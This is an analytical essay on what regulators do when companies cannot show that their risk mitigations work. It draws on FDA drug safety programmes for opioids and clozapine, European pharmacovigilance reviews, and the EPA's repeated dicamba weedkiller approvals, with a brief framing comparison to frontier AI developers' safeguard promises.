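# What regulators do when industry supplies little evidence that its risk mitigations work

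## Why an unproven safety measure is a problem for a regulator

Many dangerous products are legal to sell because a company has promised to limit the danger. A drug company trains the doctors who prescribe its medicine. A chemical plant gives its workers respirators, a pesticide maker prints spraying rules on the label, and a technology firm signs contracts about who may see its users' data. The regulator, the public body that grants or withdraws permission, must decide how far to rely on that promise. Often, nobody has studied whether the measure reduces harm, or the only studies come from the company and address an easier question.

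Regulators have faced this problem for decades in medicines, chemicals, pesticides, tobacco products and data protection, and have handled it very differently. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) now make promises about their safeguards (the protections they build into a model or the service that offers it) similar to those companies made in these older fields. The older cases are some of the best evidence on what happens when a regulator accepts such promises and when it does not.

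### Mitigation and residual risk

A mitigation is a measure that a company or regulator adopts to make harm from a product less likely or less severe while the product stays in use. Each field has its own name for it. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module XVI* (2024) calls it a "risk minimisation measure", a term that covers anything from a warning in the package leaflet or a smaller pack to a rule that only accredited hospitals may give the drug. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require a programme of such measures, called a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS).

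The FDA's *REMS Logic Model* (2024), a draft guide for companies, separates measures that inform people from measures that act on their behaviour directly, such as requiring a patient to have a laboratory test before the pharmacy dispenses the drug. The FDA expects that direct measures may work better but may also burden patients and hospitals more. When discussing measures that inform, it warns companies that "knowledge does not necessarily translate to behavior".

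Residual risk is the risk that remains after mitigations have had their actual effect. A company can estimate it by assuming that everyone reads the label and follows it, but people near the product are exposed to the risk that results from what users really do.

### Three questions about a mitigation

"Does it work?" is really three questions. Is the measure in place? Do people follow it? Does harm fall as a result?

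A regulator might allow a drug that causes birth defects on condition that doctors order a pregnancy test before each prescription. The company can show from its own files that the measure is in place, by counting the letters it sent and the doctors it trained. Measuring adherence, the degree to which users follow the restrictions on a product, requires checking medical records to see whether the tests took place. Measuring the effect on harm requires counting the affected pregnancies and estimating how many there would have been without the rule.

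The European Medicines Agency wants studies to assess how far a safety measure reached its audience, how far it produced the intended knowledge and behaviour, and, where measurable, whether the intended health outcomes followed. It also wants companies to set their criteria for success beforehand. In the cases below, an effectiveness study means one that examines behaviour or harm in real use, not only whether the measure reached its audience.

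Evidence that a measure was delivered or improved knowledge is only weak evidence that it changed behaviour or outcomes. *Methodological review* surveyed randomised trials in health literacy. Every trial that tried to improve patients' knowledge of their medicines succeeded, but only two of the eight that tried to get patients to take the medicines properly did. Teaching people about diabetes improved their knowledge in all four trials but their blood sugar in none of three. Mental illness was an exception. Most interventions improved knowledge of depression, and most trials that measured stigma or willingness to seek or offer help found improvements there too. Better knowledge therefore sometimes carries over into conduct, but a regulator can't assume that it will.

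Evidence about mitigations for medicines is patchy in the same way. Vora, Artime and colleagues (2018), in *A review of studies evaluating the effectiveness of risk minimisation measures*, searched the EU's register of studies on medicines already on sale and found 19 that evaluated a mitigation, among 872 records. The register covers many kinds of study, so these figures don't show how many mitigations went untested, but 19 is a small number for a whole continent. *Risk Minimisation Evaluation with Process Indicators and Behavioural or Health Outcomes* (2020), a systematic review, covered 102 European evaluations, each of one product. Only 18 measured both how well the company had carried out the measure and what happened to behaviour or health afterwards, and nine of those looked at health or safety.

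The survey results in that review are not very encouraging, even on delivery. In the median survey of health professionals, 57% had received the material. The median for knowledge was 77% among professionals and 47% among patients. Three evaluations reported whether better delivery and uptake went along with better outcomes. One found a trend in that direction, but it was not statistically significant.

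A small Danish study, *Impact of a Treatment Guide on Intravenous Fluids*, shows the same drop-off from one step to the next within a single measure. Of the clinicians who received a guide on giving fluids safely, 80% read it, and most readers found it useful, but about a third said they had changed their prescribing. The percentages are rough because the sample had only 22 people, and a reported change in prescribing does not show that fewer patients were injured.

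### Why evidence about harm is scarce

A safety programme's effect is hard to measure partly because the FDA often requires the programme from the day it approves a drug, which leaves no earlier period for comparison. The company has to take a baseline from its clinical trials, the literature or other drugs. If the drug treats a rare disease, there may be too few patients for any statistical test to detect an effect. If harm falls, the programme may or may not be the cause, because over the same period insurers revise what they pay for, journals and newspapers report the danger, and the prescribing information gets a new warning.

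The cheapest source of data is the reports of side effects that doctors and patients send in unprompted. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module XVI Addendum II* (2024) describes how these reports can make an effective measure look like a failure or a useless one look like a success. A new warning makes people more alert, so reports may rise even while injuries fall. Once a side effect is well known, people often stop reporting it, so reports may fall while injuries stay the same. The agency does not accept a comparison of reporting trends between a medicine and its alternatives as adequate proof, on its own, that a measure works. It does think that continued reports of a very severe outcome can support other evidence that a measure is failing.

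There is a plainer reason too: a company that already has its permission gains little by paying for a study that might end it.

This matters because a programme can be well run without being effective. In its guide, the FDA describes a case in which a programme meets its own targets but the harm remains worrying, and it tells companies to re-evaluate the programme when that happens. It also describes the reverse, in which a programme misses its targets but patients are fine. In that case, something else may be protecting them and the programme may be unnecessary, or the company may have picked the wrong targets.

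### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a product would cause 100 injuries a year without mitigation, and the law allows 20. The company proposes a training course for users. If the course prevents a share *e* of the injuries, the residual risk is 100 × (1 − *e*) injuries a year.

| Share of injuries the course prevents | Injuries left per year | Within the limit of 20? |
| --- | --- | --- |
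| 90% | 10 | Yes |
| 80% | 20 | Only just |
| 50% | 50 | No |
| 0% | 100 | No |

The product and the company's description of the course are the same in every row. If nobody has measured *e*, the regulator cannot tell from the application which row applies, and the value it assumes determines its decision.

*e* depends on the answers to all three questions. Suppose the course reaches 90% of users, 80% of those follow it, and it prevents 90% of the injuries among those who follow it. It then prevents 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65%, of all injuries, which leaves 35 and puts the product well over the limit. This assumes that careless users were in no more danger than careful ones to begin with. If they were, more injuries would remain. If the course reached only 57% of users, the median for receipt in the European surveys of health professionals, it would leave 43 injuries even if it worked perfectly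 on everyone it reached.

A regulator could weigh several rows instead of picking one. Suppose it thinks there is an 85% chance that the course prevents 90% of injuries and a 15% chance that it does nothing. The average is 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 100, or 23.5 injuries, which is still too many. The regulator would have to be about 89% sure that the course works to bring the average down to 20. Without a study, that is a lot of confidence to have in the course, and the 85% is also an assumption.

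### Burden of proof and presumption

Courts have always had to decide cases on incomplete evidence, and regulators use two of their devices.

*Presumptions as Moral Heuristics* (Crummey, 2025) describes presumptions as practical instructions to act as if something is true unless and until the evidence meets a set standard. A decision-maker can follow such an instruction without believing it is true. For example, a criminal court acts as if the accused is innocent, and in private law a person who has been missing for a certain number of years counts as dead.

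The burden of proof determines who must produce evidence and who loses if it is missing. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, an economic analysis, describes the rule's function as dividing up the task of presenting evidence. If the burden lies on the plaintiff and nobody presents any evidence, the plaintiff loses.

For an unmeasured mitigation, the two devices have much the same effect. If the company must prove that its training course works, the regulator assumes until then that it does not, and starts from the bottom row of the table. If the regulator, or a group that opposes the product, must prove that the course fails, the regulator accepts the company's own figure until then.

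It is often clear who bears the burden of proof for a product as a whole. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) explains that countries that require approval before sale reverse the usual burden by treating the product as dangerous until the business has done the scientific work to show that it is safe. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official EU summary, medicines, pesticides and food additives fall under this rule, while for most other products consumers have to demonstrate the danger.

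Who bears the burden of proof is much less clear for a mitigation than for the product itself, especially once the product is on the market. A company may have proved years ago that its drug treats a disease, and may now run a training course to reduce a known danger of the drug, but no one has measured the course's effect. It is then unclear whether the company must show that the course works to keep selling the drug, or the regulator must justify withdrawing it.

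A regulator can ask for the study, which a civil court usually cannot do. The European Medicines Agency advises national authorities to request one where a measure addresses a risk of major importance to patients and public health. It suggests, for example, a first evaluation within 12 to 24 months and a full one within four years. The product stays on sale in the meantime. This is deferral, which means letting a product or a mitigation continue while the question of effectiveness remains open. If the course in the example prevents half the injuries, four years of waiting means 200 injuries, compared with the 80 the law would have tolerated.

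### What each mistake costs

If the regulator assumes that the course prevents 90% of injuries when the course actually does nothing, it will allow the product, and 100 people a year will be hurt instead of the expected 10. If the course does prevent 90% of injuries but the regulator assumes it does nothing, the regulator will bar a product that would have caused 10 injuries a year, half the legal limit, and everyone who would have benefited from the product will go without it.

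Restricting a medicine can itself harm patients. The European Medicines Agency's list of unintended results includes patients switching to a drug that is less safe for them, patients getting no treatment although an alternative exists, and doctors withholding a medicine from people who would have benefited and whom the restriction never covered. These harms are harder to see than side effects, because reports of a drug's side effects don't include patients who never received it.

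When one kind of mistake is worse than the other, the law sets its rules of proof to make the worse one less likely. A speech published by the UK Supreme Court gives the standard contrast between criminal trials and disputes over money. Criminal courts demand strong proof because convicting an innocent person is a grave injustice, worse than acquitting a guilty one. In a dispute over money, both parties stand to lose the same thing, so there is generally no reason to favour either. Decisions about risky products don't reliably fit either pattern. Barring a product may well be the worse mistake if it is the last drug that might help a dying patient, but allowing it is more likely to be the worse mistake if it has close substitutes.

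The European Commission asks decision-makers to compare the costs of acting and of not acting, in the short and long term, and to put health before economic considerations. It calls the choice of an acceptable level of risk "an eminently political responsibility". In the example, the acceptable level is the limit of 20. Whether the course prevents 90% of injuries is a question of fact that no political process can settle. But a regulator that assumes the 90% figure without evidence has also chosen which mistake to risk, perhaps without realizing it.

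### What a regulator can do

Faced with a mitigation that nobody has shown to work, a regulator has roughly six responses open to it.

- It can leave the measure in place and ask again for evidence, as the FDA has done with some of its drug safety programmes.
- It can approve the product for a limited time, so that permission ends on a set date unless the regulator renews it, as happened with the weedkiller dicamba.
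- It can give the measure no credit and assess the product as if the measure did not exist, which is the point in dispute when regulators ask whether to assume that chemical workers wear protective equipment.
- It can make the company prove that the measure works, the duty at issue in TikTok's transfers of data to China.
- It can refuse permission, the default for flavoured e-cigarettes in the United States; a court can also undo a permission afterwards, as with the European approval of chromium trioxide.
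- It can suspend a product already on sale, which is what happened to the medicine hydroxyethyl starch after users did not follow its restrictions.

The cases run from the mildest response to the strictest, but the order is rough because the severity of each response depends heavily on how a regulator uses it. A temporary approval that the regulator always renews is hardly different from leaving the measure alone, and a refusal that one good study can reverse may burden a company less than a long suspension.

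## US drug safety programmes kept in force without proof that they worked

The FDA has left its REMS programmes in place while continuing to ask for evidence that they work. In 2007 Congress gave the agency the power to require them, after the painkiller Vioxx turned out to be associated with many deaths from heart attack and stroke. Many have run for years without anyone knowing whether they protect patients. The FDA eventually made a thorough study of the programme for the schizophrenia drug clozapine, and decided to end the programme.

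### What the FDA can require

The FDA can require a safety programme when a drug's risks might otherwise outweigh its benefits. It can do so before approval, or later if new safety information appears. HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2013), an audit by the watchdog of the department that includes the FDA, sets out the rules. The lightest programmes consist of a medication guide, a paper handout for patients. Others add a communication plan, in which the company writes to doctors about the risk. For the most dangerous drugs, the FDA adds "elements to assure safe use". These can require doctors to train, pharmacies to become certified, patients to join a registry, or pharmacists to see a laboratory result before dispensing the drug.

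The law allows these strict elements only for a drug that the FDA would otherwise reject or take off the market. If the elements have no effect, then by the FDA's own judgement the drug is too dangerous to sell.

The company runs the programme and also assesses it, normally 18 months, three years and seven years after it begins. The FDA writes an assessment plan for each programme, listing the data it wants, such as the number of patients in the registry or a survey of what they understand. A company that breaks the terms of the programme faces fines and can lose the right to ship the drug. In 2013, however, the FDA could not enforce the assessment plan. It could punish a company for submitting no assessment, but not for leaving out the data that would show whether the programme worked.

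### What the inspector general found in 2013

The FDA approved 199 programmes between 2008 and 2011. The inspector general examined the latest assessments of 49 of them and found that 23 lacked information the FDA had asked for. The FDA's reviewers recommended notifying the company of this in only six of the 23 cases. Ten assessments arrived late, usually by a few weeks, and the FDA took no enforcement action over any of them.

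The inspector general then counted what the FDA's own reviewers had concluded about each programme.

| Strictest part of the programme | Met all goals | Did not meet all goals | FDA could not tell | FDA gave no verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medication guide | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Communication plan | 2 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Elements to assure safe use | 1 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| All 49 programmes | 7 | 21 | 17 | 4 |

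Only one of the 19 strict programmes met all its goals, though programmes based only on leaflets probably have easier goals. A programme could miss a goal without patients coming to harm. Programmes most often fell short on patients' or prescribers' knowledge of the risk.

Of the 17 programmes that the FDA could not judge, eight had left out necessary information and five had relied on surveys that the FDA considered too poor to use. The FDA was partly responsible for the poor surveys, because its plans did not specify the required sample size. The law also required the FDA to evaluate the strict elements of at least one drug every year, but by the end of 2011 it had done so only once, for the acne drug isotretinoin.

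The FDA's repeated requests achieved little. In 11 programmes, its reviewers had already found a total of 22 faults that might weaken the protection, and 19 were still there when the next assessments came in.

The inspector general recommended that the FDA consider taking a drug off the market if its programme kept missing its goals after several modifications. It also recommended that the FDA ask Congress for the power to enforce its assessment plans. The FDA was noncommittal about asking Congress but accepted every other recommendation. It warned that the effect of these programmes would always be hard to measure.

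Between December 2011 and 2015, the FDA issued or revised 42 programmes with strict requirements, more than half of them for drugs that treat rare diseases. It ended three programmes over the same period. Neither its website nor its publications contained data showing that the programmes had made the drugs safer.

### Two opioid programmes

The HHS Office of Inspector General returned to the subject in *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020), which examined two programmes for opioid painkillers from 2011 to 2017.

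The first programme covered fast-acting fentanyl products, such as lozenges and nasal sprays, which are 50 to 100 times as powerful as morphine. The FDA had approved them for sudden pain in cancer patients who had built up a tolerance by taking opioids regularly. Patients without that tolerance are more likely to die because their breathing slows. Doctors and pharmacists had to train and enrol, and patients had to sign a form saying they understood the risks.

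The companies' data often did not address the programme's goals. They submitted surveys of whether doctors knew that switching patients between products was dangerous, when the question was whether doctors were doing it safely. They also submitted side-effect reports to show whether only tolerant patients were getting the drugs, but the reports did not record tolerance. The FDA requested better data after each assessment from 2014 onwards. The better data in the December 2015 assessment suggested that 42% of patients had not been tolerant when they first received the drug. The figure in the next assessment was 35% to 55%, depending on the product. The FDA's own analysis suggested that abuse was also rising, although the agency later found that the abuse figures were inflated.

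In December 2017, the FDA concluded that the programme, then six years old, was not meeting its main goal. In March 2019, it announced that prescribers would have to document each patient's tolerance and that outpatients would go into a registry.

The second programme covered long-acting opioids such as extended-release oxycodone and relied mainly on voluntary training for prescribers. The companies were supposed to train 80,000 prescribers after two years, 160,000 after three and 192,000 after four. They trained 37,512, 66,881 and 88,316, less than half the target each time. They also reported that prescribing and harm were falling, but the FDA pointed out that both had been falling since before the programme started, so it could not tell whether the training had contributed.

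Slow FDA reviews made the problem worse. The agency took more than a year to respond to the assessment it received in 2015. The next assessment arrived five weeks after that response and used the same inadequate methods.

In 2018, the FDA changed the programme's goal from reducing addiction, overdose and death to educating prescribers and informing patients. The new goal is much easier to measure, but a programme could meet it without preventing any overdoses.

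The inspector general wanted the training to be compulsory, as had nearly all members of an FDA advisory committee in 2016. The FDA refused, saying that compulsory training would need a restrictive system like the one for fentanyl but on a much larger scale, which could deter doctors and cut patients off from their medicines. The inspector general suggested that the FDA could reduce the burden by accepting the opioid training that most states already require for a medical licence.

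Neither side had good evidence that trained doctors prescribe more safely, and the fentanyl programme gives reason to doubt it. Its training was compulsory, but a large share of patients still received a drug that was dangerous for them. Companies could also undermine their own programme. In 2019, a jury convicted executives of one fentanyl manufacturer of bribing practitioners to prescribe its product for unapproved uses.

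### Changes to the assessment rules

The rules on assessments have become somewhat tighter. Since a 2012 change in the law, every assessment has had to address how far the programme is meeting each of its goals, or whether the goals or the programme should change. Previously this applied only to strict elements. The FDA issued draft guidance on planning and reporting assessments in 2019 and set up a working group on its review process in 2020. In a 2024 draft guide, it asked companies to plan a programme's evaluation while they are designing the programme. Draft guidance is not binding, however, and the FDA relaxed one of its own standards by extending its target for reviewing an assessment from 60 days to six months.

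On 31 March 2025, the HHS Office of Inspector General closed its 2013 recommendations on enforceable plans and timely reviews, which it now lists as implemented. The first asked the FDA only to seek the power to enforce its plans, so the closure does not establish that Congress granted that power. None of these changes made a study of behaviour or harm compulsory, whereas European regulators required one for the medicine hydroxyethyl starch.

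### Why the FDA kept the programmes

The FDA had reasons to be patient. Taking a drug off the market harms the patients who depend on it, and dropping the programme might expose them to the danger it was meant to control. Fining the company or declaring its drug illegally labelled could interrupt supply. The FDA also told the inspector general that a programme can miss its goals through no fault of the company, and that the agency would then generally modify the programme.

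Each of these reasons is sensible, but together they mean that missing evidence almost never changes the decision. The company can keep submitting weak assessments and the FDA can keep asking for better ones indefinitely, while the drug and the programme both continue. This matters more because a programme that restricts access to a drug can do harm as well as fail to work.

### The end of the clozapine programme

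Clozapine is the only drug the FDA has approved for schizophrenia that other drugs fail to control. It can cause severe neutropenia, a drastic shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection. The FDA approved it in 1989. According to the drug's label at the time, the risk was 1.3% in the first year, and 35% of the 112 cases reported worldwide by the end of 1986 had been fatal. Patients had to have a weekly blood test to receive the drug.

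By 1997, the manufacturer had evidence for relaxing this rule. Its data on 96,821 American patients showed 8.6 cases per 1,000 patient-years in the first six months of treatment and 0.7 between six months and two years. An advisory committee recommended making the tests optional after the first year, but the FDA kept them compulsory and made them less frequent.

In 2015, the FDA merged six separate company schemes for clozapine into one REMS. According to the FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products* (2024), a briefing for its outside advisers, the new programme never operated as designed. In 2016, the manufacturers estimated that 52% of patients would not get their clozapine if the system required a current test result, though some of those patients may have had a current result that nobody had entered. The FDA decided not to enforce the requirement. A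 new computer system disrupted treatment again in November 2021, and the FDA suspended more of the rules. By October 2024, it was enforcing none of the main conditions for dispensing the drug and estimated that about 65% of outpatients were taking part in the programme.

Seven assessments did not show whether the programme helped. Some users entered blood counts in the wrong units, so that a healthy count of 8,000 became 8. The number of patients with apparent severe neutropenia jumped from 176 in one reporting period to 5,467 in the next. In the last two periods, doctors reported harm from neutropenia in 319 and 390 patients, but the manufacturers learned anything about the outcome for only seven. The FDA concluded that neither it nor the manufacturers could determine how much the programme had contributed to reducing the risk.

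How much the programme reduced access to clozapine is also uncertain. About 148,000 Americans received the drug from outpatient pharmacies in 2023, while an estimated 814,000 to 1.2 million had schizophrenia that resisted other treatment. The programme can't account for all of that gap, because clozapine has other dangerous side effects, including seizures and inflammation of the heart, and many patients struggle to see a psychiatrist. The number of patients on the drug was also fairly stable from 2016 to 2023, although such totals would not show delays and interruptions in treatment. The briefing originally said that full enforcement could have withheld or delayed treatment for over 45,000 patients a year. In a correction, FDA (2024) withdrew that figure and reported that 64,208 patients had obtained clozapine through exceptions to the rules. Without the exceptions, some of them would presumably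 have missed treatment for a time.

Going without clozapine can be very dangerous. In a trial of 956 patients at high risk of suicide, the chance over two years of a significant suicide attempt, or of needing hospital care or closer monitoring because of imminent risk, was 24% on clozapine and 32% on another antipsychotic, a difference of 80 patients per 1,000. Estimates of severe neutropenia range from 4 to 13 patients per 1,000 in the first year. These outcomes are not equally serious, and most people with schizophrenia are at lower risk of suicide than those in the trial, but the comparison shows that a rule that keeps even a modest share of high-risk patients off the drug could do more harm than it prevents.

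The FDA announced a re-evaluation of the programme in 2023. FDA's *Information on Clozapine* (2025) describes three studies that the agency commissioned or joined, using hospital researchers, veterans' health records and its own network of insurance and medical data. They found lower compliance with blood testing than the programme's own forms, which showed that more than 90% of patients had the expected number of tests. In the insurance data, which also covered doctors outside the programme, new patients had a median of 2.1 tests a month in one study and 3.1 in another, when the label called for one a week. At most 10% of treatment periods followed the schedule exactly. Even so, the studies found very few deaths, and in the veterans' records only 0.4% of patients developed severe neutropenia within a year.

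In November 2024, the FDA asked its advisers whether the clozapine programme's requirements to document blood tests and to educate health professionals were necessary for safe use. Healio (2024) reported that they voted 14 to 1 against each. One adviser, the epidemiologist Sascha Dublin, hoped for ways to support monitoring without "a punitive and technocratic approach", according to Psychiatric News' *FDA Panel Votes 14-1 Against Clozapine* (2024). The Hospitalist noted that the FDA did not ask them to vote on abolishing the programme. The FDA stopped expecting anyone to take part in February 2025, and FDA (2025) gives 13 June as the date of formal removal. The agency still recommends the blood tests on the same schedule, but pharmacists no longer have to check for a result before they dispense the drug.

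I think the decision was reasonable, but the evidence for it has a gap.

The studies show that deaths were rare when doctors tested less often than the label advised, but the programme may be part of the reason. American patients had received clozapine under some form of restricted distribution since 1989, and many doctors learned to prescribe it under those rules, so the studies do not show what would have happened without a programme. The manufacturers' group, CPMG (2024), told the advisers that the programme gave participants a way to document that they followed the testing rules, which is a much weaker claim than that it prevented infections.

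The FDA therefore ended the programme when its effect was about as uncertain as it had been for a decade. But the agency had now examined for itself how often doctors tested and how often patients died, instead of waiting for the manufacturers' next assessment. It could have done much of this sooner. The hospital researchers and the veterans' study both used records going back to 2000, and the FDA had known since 2016 that full enforcement might cut off half the patients.

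## The weedkiller dicamba and its repeated temporary approvals

The FDA's drug safety programmes had no end date, so the agency could keep asking for better evidence without having to decide anything. A time-limited approval should prevent that. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has approved one use of the weedkiller dicamba four times since 2016, always with an expiry date and with restrictions meant to keep the chemical off other people's plants. Reports of damage continued under the first three approvals, and courts struck down the second and third before they expired.

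### How dicamba reaches other fields

Dicamba mimics a plant hormone and makes broadleaf plants grow abnormally. Farmers long used it mainly before planting, or on crops such as corn that tolerate it naturally. Then Monsanto (now part of Bayer) and other companies developed soybean and cotton plants that survive it, which let farmers spray dicamba "over the top" of a growing crop to kill weeds that other herbicides no longer controlled. This moved spraying into the warmer months, when neighbours' plants are also growing.

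EPA's *Registration of Dicamba for Use on Dicamba-Tolerant Crops* describes three ways dicamba escapes. Wind carries fine droplets away during spraying (drift). Dicamba can also evaporate from the crop and move through the air for several days (volatility), and rain or irrigation can wash it off the field.

Most restrictions deal with only one of these routes. A buffer, an unsprayed strip on the downwind side of the field, gives droplets room to land, but vapour can travel much further. Temperature limits and cut-off dates target vapour, because dicamba evaporates more in the heat. An early cut-off date also keeps spraying to a time when fewer sensitive plants have come up nearby. Additives called volatility-reducing agents keep the spray from becoming acidic, which would turn dicamba into a form that evaporates more easily. Limits on the time of day help farmers avoid temperature inversions,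 in which warm air traps the cooler air below it, and any dicamba in that air, near the ground.

The EPA may approve a pesticide only if it will not cause "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment", a test that weighs harm against benefit. For dicamba, the result depends heavily on how well restrictions on its use limit the harm.

### The approvals of 2016 and 2018

The U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona's *Order* (2024), the later of the two court rulings, recounts the early approvals. In 2016 the EPA approved three over-the-top products for two years, with restrictions that it expected to "eliminate any offsite exposures". It received about 1,400 reports of damage in 2017, the first growing season. The EPA then adopted tighter rules that Monsanto had proposed, and received about 3,000 reports the next season.

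On 31 October 2018, the EPA renewed the approvals for another two years. Only certified applicators could now spray, and only from an hour after sunrise until two hours before sunset. They had to stop spraying 45 days after planting soybeans and 60 days after planting cotton. The downwind buffer was 110 feet, and in some counties with protected plants farmers also had to leave a 57-foot buffer on every side.

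The EPA knew that the evidence was incomplete. Only three of its field studies covered days with sustained temperatures above 90°F (32°C), although heat was a known cause of the problem, and only one recorded how acidic the spray was. The agency therefore put off resolving these gaps, renewing the approval on condition that the companies provide new studies of vapour, temperature and harm to trees and shrubs by a set deadline. There were about 3,300 reports of damage in the 2019 season.

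### The appeals court ruling of June 2020

In June 2020, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit struck down the approvals because substantial evidence did not support them. According to the Arizona court, the appeals judges found that the EPA had understated how much dicamba farmers sprayed and how much damage went unreported, and had refused to estimate the damage. They also found that the EPA had failed to consider that many users did not follow the label, that some farmers felt forced to buy tolerant seed to protect themselves from their neighbours' spray, and that the dispute was dividing farming communities.

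The EPA had assumed that farmers would follow the risk-reduction instructions on the label, but the evidence before it showed that these were "difficult if not impossible" to follow. Limits on spraying during wind and temperature inversions could leave growers with as little as 44 hours of lawful spraying time. Adding a condition to a label lowers the estimated risk, but it can also make farmers less likely to follow the label, which the EPA had not considered.

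The court thought it very unlikely that the EPA could justify the same approvals again. The EPA cancelled the products within days but let farmers use what they had already bought.

### Reapproval four months later

On 27 October 2020, after a court had found its evidence inadequate, the EPA approved over-the-top dicamba again. The new approval was for five years, longer than before, and was now unconditional, so the EPA must have concluded that it needed no more data.

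The EPA tightened the restrictions by increasing the downwind buffer from 110 to 240 feet, requiring a volatility-reducing agent, and banning spraying after 30 June on soybeans and 30 July on cotton. The agency was 90% confident that dicamba would stay on the field.

Some of these measures had evidence behind them. Studies submitted by the manufacturers found that the additives cut volatility by 85% to 99.9%. The EPA calculated that the June date could have prevented 55% of past reports, though the July date would have prevented less than 5%. But the EPA's ecological assessment could not rule out vapour damage over wide areas, and the agency could not name any single measure certain to stop the vapour. It had no estimate of how many farmers would use the additives as required. It also decided against requiring a second additive, which reduces drift, partly because the two together would have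 made dicamba about as expensive as a rival herbicide, 2,4-D.

### The 2021 season

The EPA received nearly 3,500 reports of dicamba damage in 2021, a year when reports should have fallen sharply if the agency had been right. It acknowledged "little change in number, severity, or geographic extent". The reports alleged damage to more than a million acres of soybeans that could not tolerate dicamba.

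| Growing season | Approval in force | Damage reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 2016 approval | About 1,400 |
| 2018 | 2016 approval with tighter rules | About 3,000 |
| 2019 | 2018 renewal | About 3,300 |
| 2020 | 2018 renewal, struck down in June | Similar to 2021 |
| 2021 | 2020 approval | Nearly 3,500 |
| 2022 to 2024 | 2020 approval, struck down in February 2024 | Fewer than in earlier years |

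Part of the early rise reflects wider use. Farmers used these products on about 21% of US soybean acres in 2017 and 2018 and on roughly a third by 2020.

The true number of incidents is probably far higher than the table shows. *Status of Over-the-Top Dicamba*, by EPA staff Tindall, Becker and colleagues (2021), cites an earlier comparison with a government survey of farmers, which suggested that only about one incident in 25 reached the agency. At that rate, 3,500 reports would mean more than 87,000 incidents. Whitlock, writing for the Texas Farm Bureau, relays the EPA's explanation that farmers didn't report incidents because they feared losing crop insurance payouts or organic certification, doubted that an investigation would lead to anything, or wanted to stay on good terms with their neighbours.

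The soybean, cotton and Farm Bureau associations objected to the count because some people might have complained to several agencies and it was unclear whether anyone had verified the injuries, according to AgWeb's *EPA Issues Report Indicating More Restrictions May Be Warranted on Dicamba Use*. These doubts about individual reports are reasonable, but even if every incident had been counted twice, a 25-fold correction for under-reporting would still put the true number at more than twelve times the number of reports.

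It is harder to say why the damage continued. Some states told the EPA that dicamba was evaporating even when applicators followed the label, while others said that applicators struggled with the label or ignored it. Tindall and colleagues also found signs that farmers had illegally sprayed older dicamba products on about 5% of tolerant soybean acres, and lawful spraying on corn may have caused some injuries. Officials in many states blamed vapour for most of the damage, but the EPA could not determine how much each cause contributed. Better training might help if farmers are breaking the rules, but not if dicamba escapes even when they follow them.

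In December 2021, Michal Freedhoff, an EPA assistant administrator, said the agency did not know whether farmers could use over-the-top dicamba without unreasonable risk to other plants, according to Insurance Journal's *EPA to Revisit Bayer Dicamba Herbicide Risks After 3,500 Reports* (2021). In 2022, a draft EPA assessment found no evidence that the 2020 measures had reduced incidents, according to DTN's *Nearly 3,500 Dicamba Reports* (2022).

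The approval still had years to run, and the EPA left it in force. The EPA later argued in court that it could only accept or reject changes that the manufacturers proposed, but the Arizona judge held that the agency could have started to cancel the products. The manufacturers proposed tighter limits for a few states, and the EPA approved them in 2022 and 2023.

Some state limits seem to have worked. In its 2026 decision memo, attached to National Family Farm Coalition's *Petition for Review* (2026), the EPA reports that incidents fell by 50% to 70% in three states with earlier cut-off dates. In Minnesota, they fell by a further 95% when the state combined its early date with a ban on spraying above 85°F (29°C). The EPA warns that weather and people tiring of reporting incidents may explain some of the decline. Even so, this is the best evidence from real use for any dicamba restriction.

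### The ruling of February 2024

The second ruling, on 6 February 2024, rested on procedure. The law requires the EPA to announce a proposed new use of a pesticide and invite comments, and in 2020 it did neither. The agency argued that the use was not new, because one over-the-top product, Tavium, still had a valid approval. The judge rejected this argument because the EPA had approved Tavium based on its similarity to products whose approvals the Ninth Circuit later struck down.

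The judge also discussed the restrictions at length, but only when choosing a remedy, which meant deciding whether the approvals could stay in force while the EPA corrected its mistake. That depended partly on whether the EPA would be likely to issue the same approvals again. The judge thought this unlikely and called the agency's reasoning circular, because it had assumed that the restrictions would stop nearly all the damage and had therefore seen no need to estimate what the damage would cost. The court stated that it was not using these points to decide whether the approvals were arbitrary. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that the restrictions were legally inadequate, although people often cite the two cases together.

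The judge expected that a proper hearing would lead at least to a conditional approval with new data requirements. The EPA held one and received more than 70,000 comments on its proposal, but in 2026 it again granted an unconditional approval.

### The two-season approval of 2026

The current approval runs from 6 February 2026 to 6 February 2028, so it covers two growing seasons. EPA (2026) called its restrictions the strongest in the agency's history. The table lists the main restrictions and the evidence for them.

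| Restriction | Compared with 2020 | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At most 1 pound of dicamba per acre a year, in two sprayings | Halved from 2 pounds | Less chemical should mean less exposure |
| 240-foot downwind buffer | Same distance | Field data on how far droplets injure plants |
| 40 ounces of volatility-reducing agent per acre | Doubled | Laboratory and field studies, but damage continued in 2021 with the agents in use |
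| Drift-reducing agent in every tank | Not compulsory in 2020, according to the Arizona court | Most of the buffer data came from sprays that contained one; the EPA found mixed results in 2020 |
| No spraying if the forecast is 95°F (35°C) or more; only half a grower's tolerant acres in a county from 85°F | Replaces the cut-off dates | Heat increases volatility; the half-acreage rule rests on reasoning |
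| No ammonium sulphate in the tank | Kept | It can increase volatility |
| Wind of 3 to 10 mph, coarse droplets, low nozzles, no aircraft | Kept | Large droplets released near the ground travel less far |
| No spraying at night or during inversions | Kept | Inversions trap dicamba near the ground; commenters said fixed hours were easier to enforce |
| No spraying if sensitive plants are next to the field downwind | Kept | Known sensitivity of the listed plants |
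| Runoff measures worth 3 points, or 6 in some areas | New | EPA scoring system; 3 points should cut the risk about tenfold |
| Certified applicators, yearly training, records | Kept | Records probably improved compliance with the old cut-off dates |

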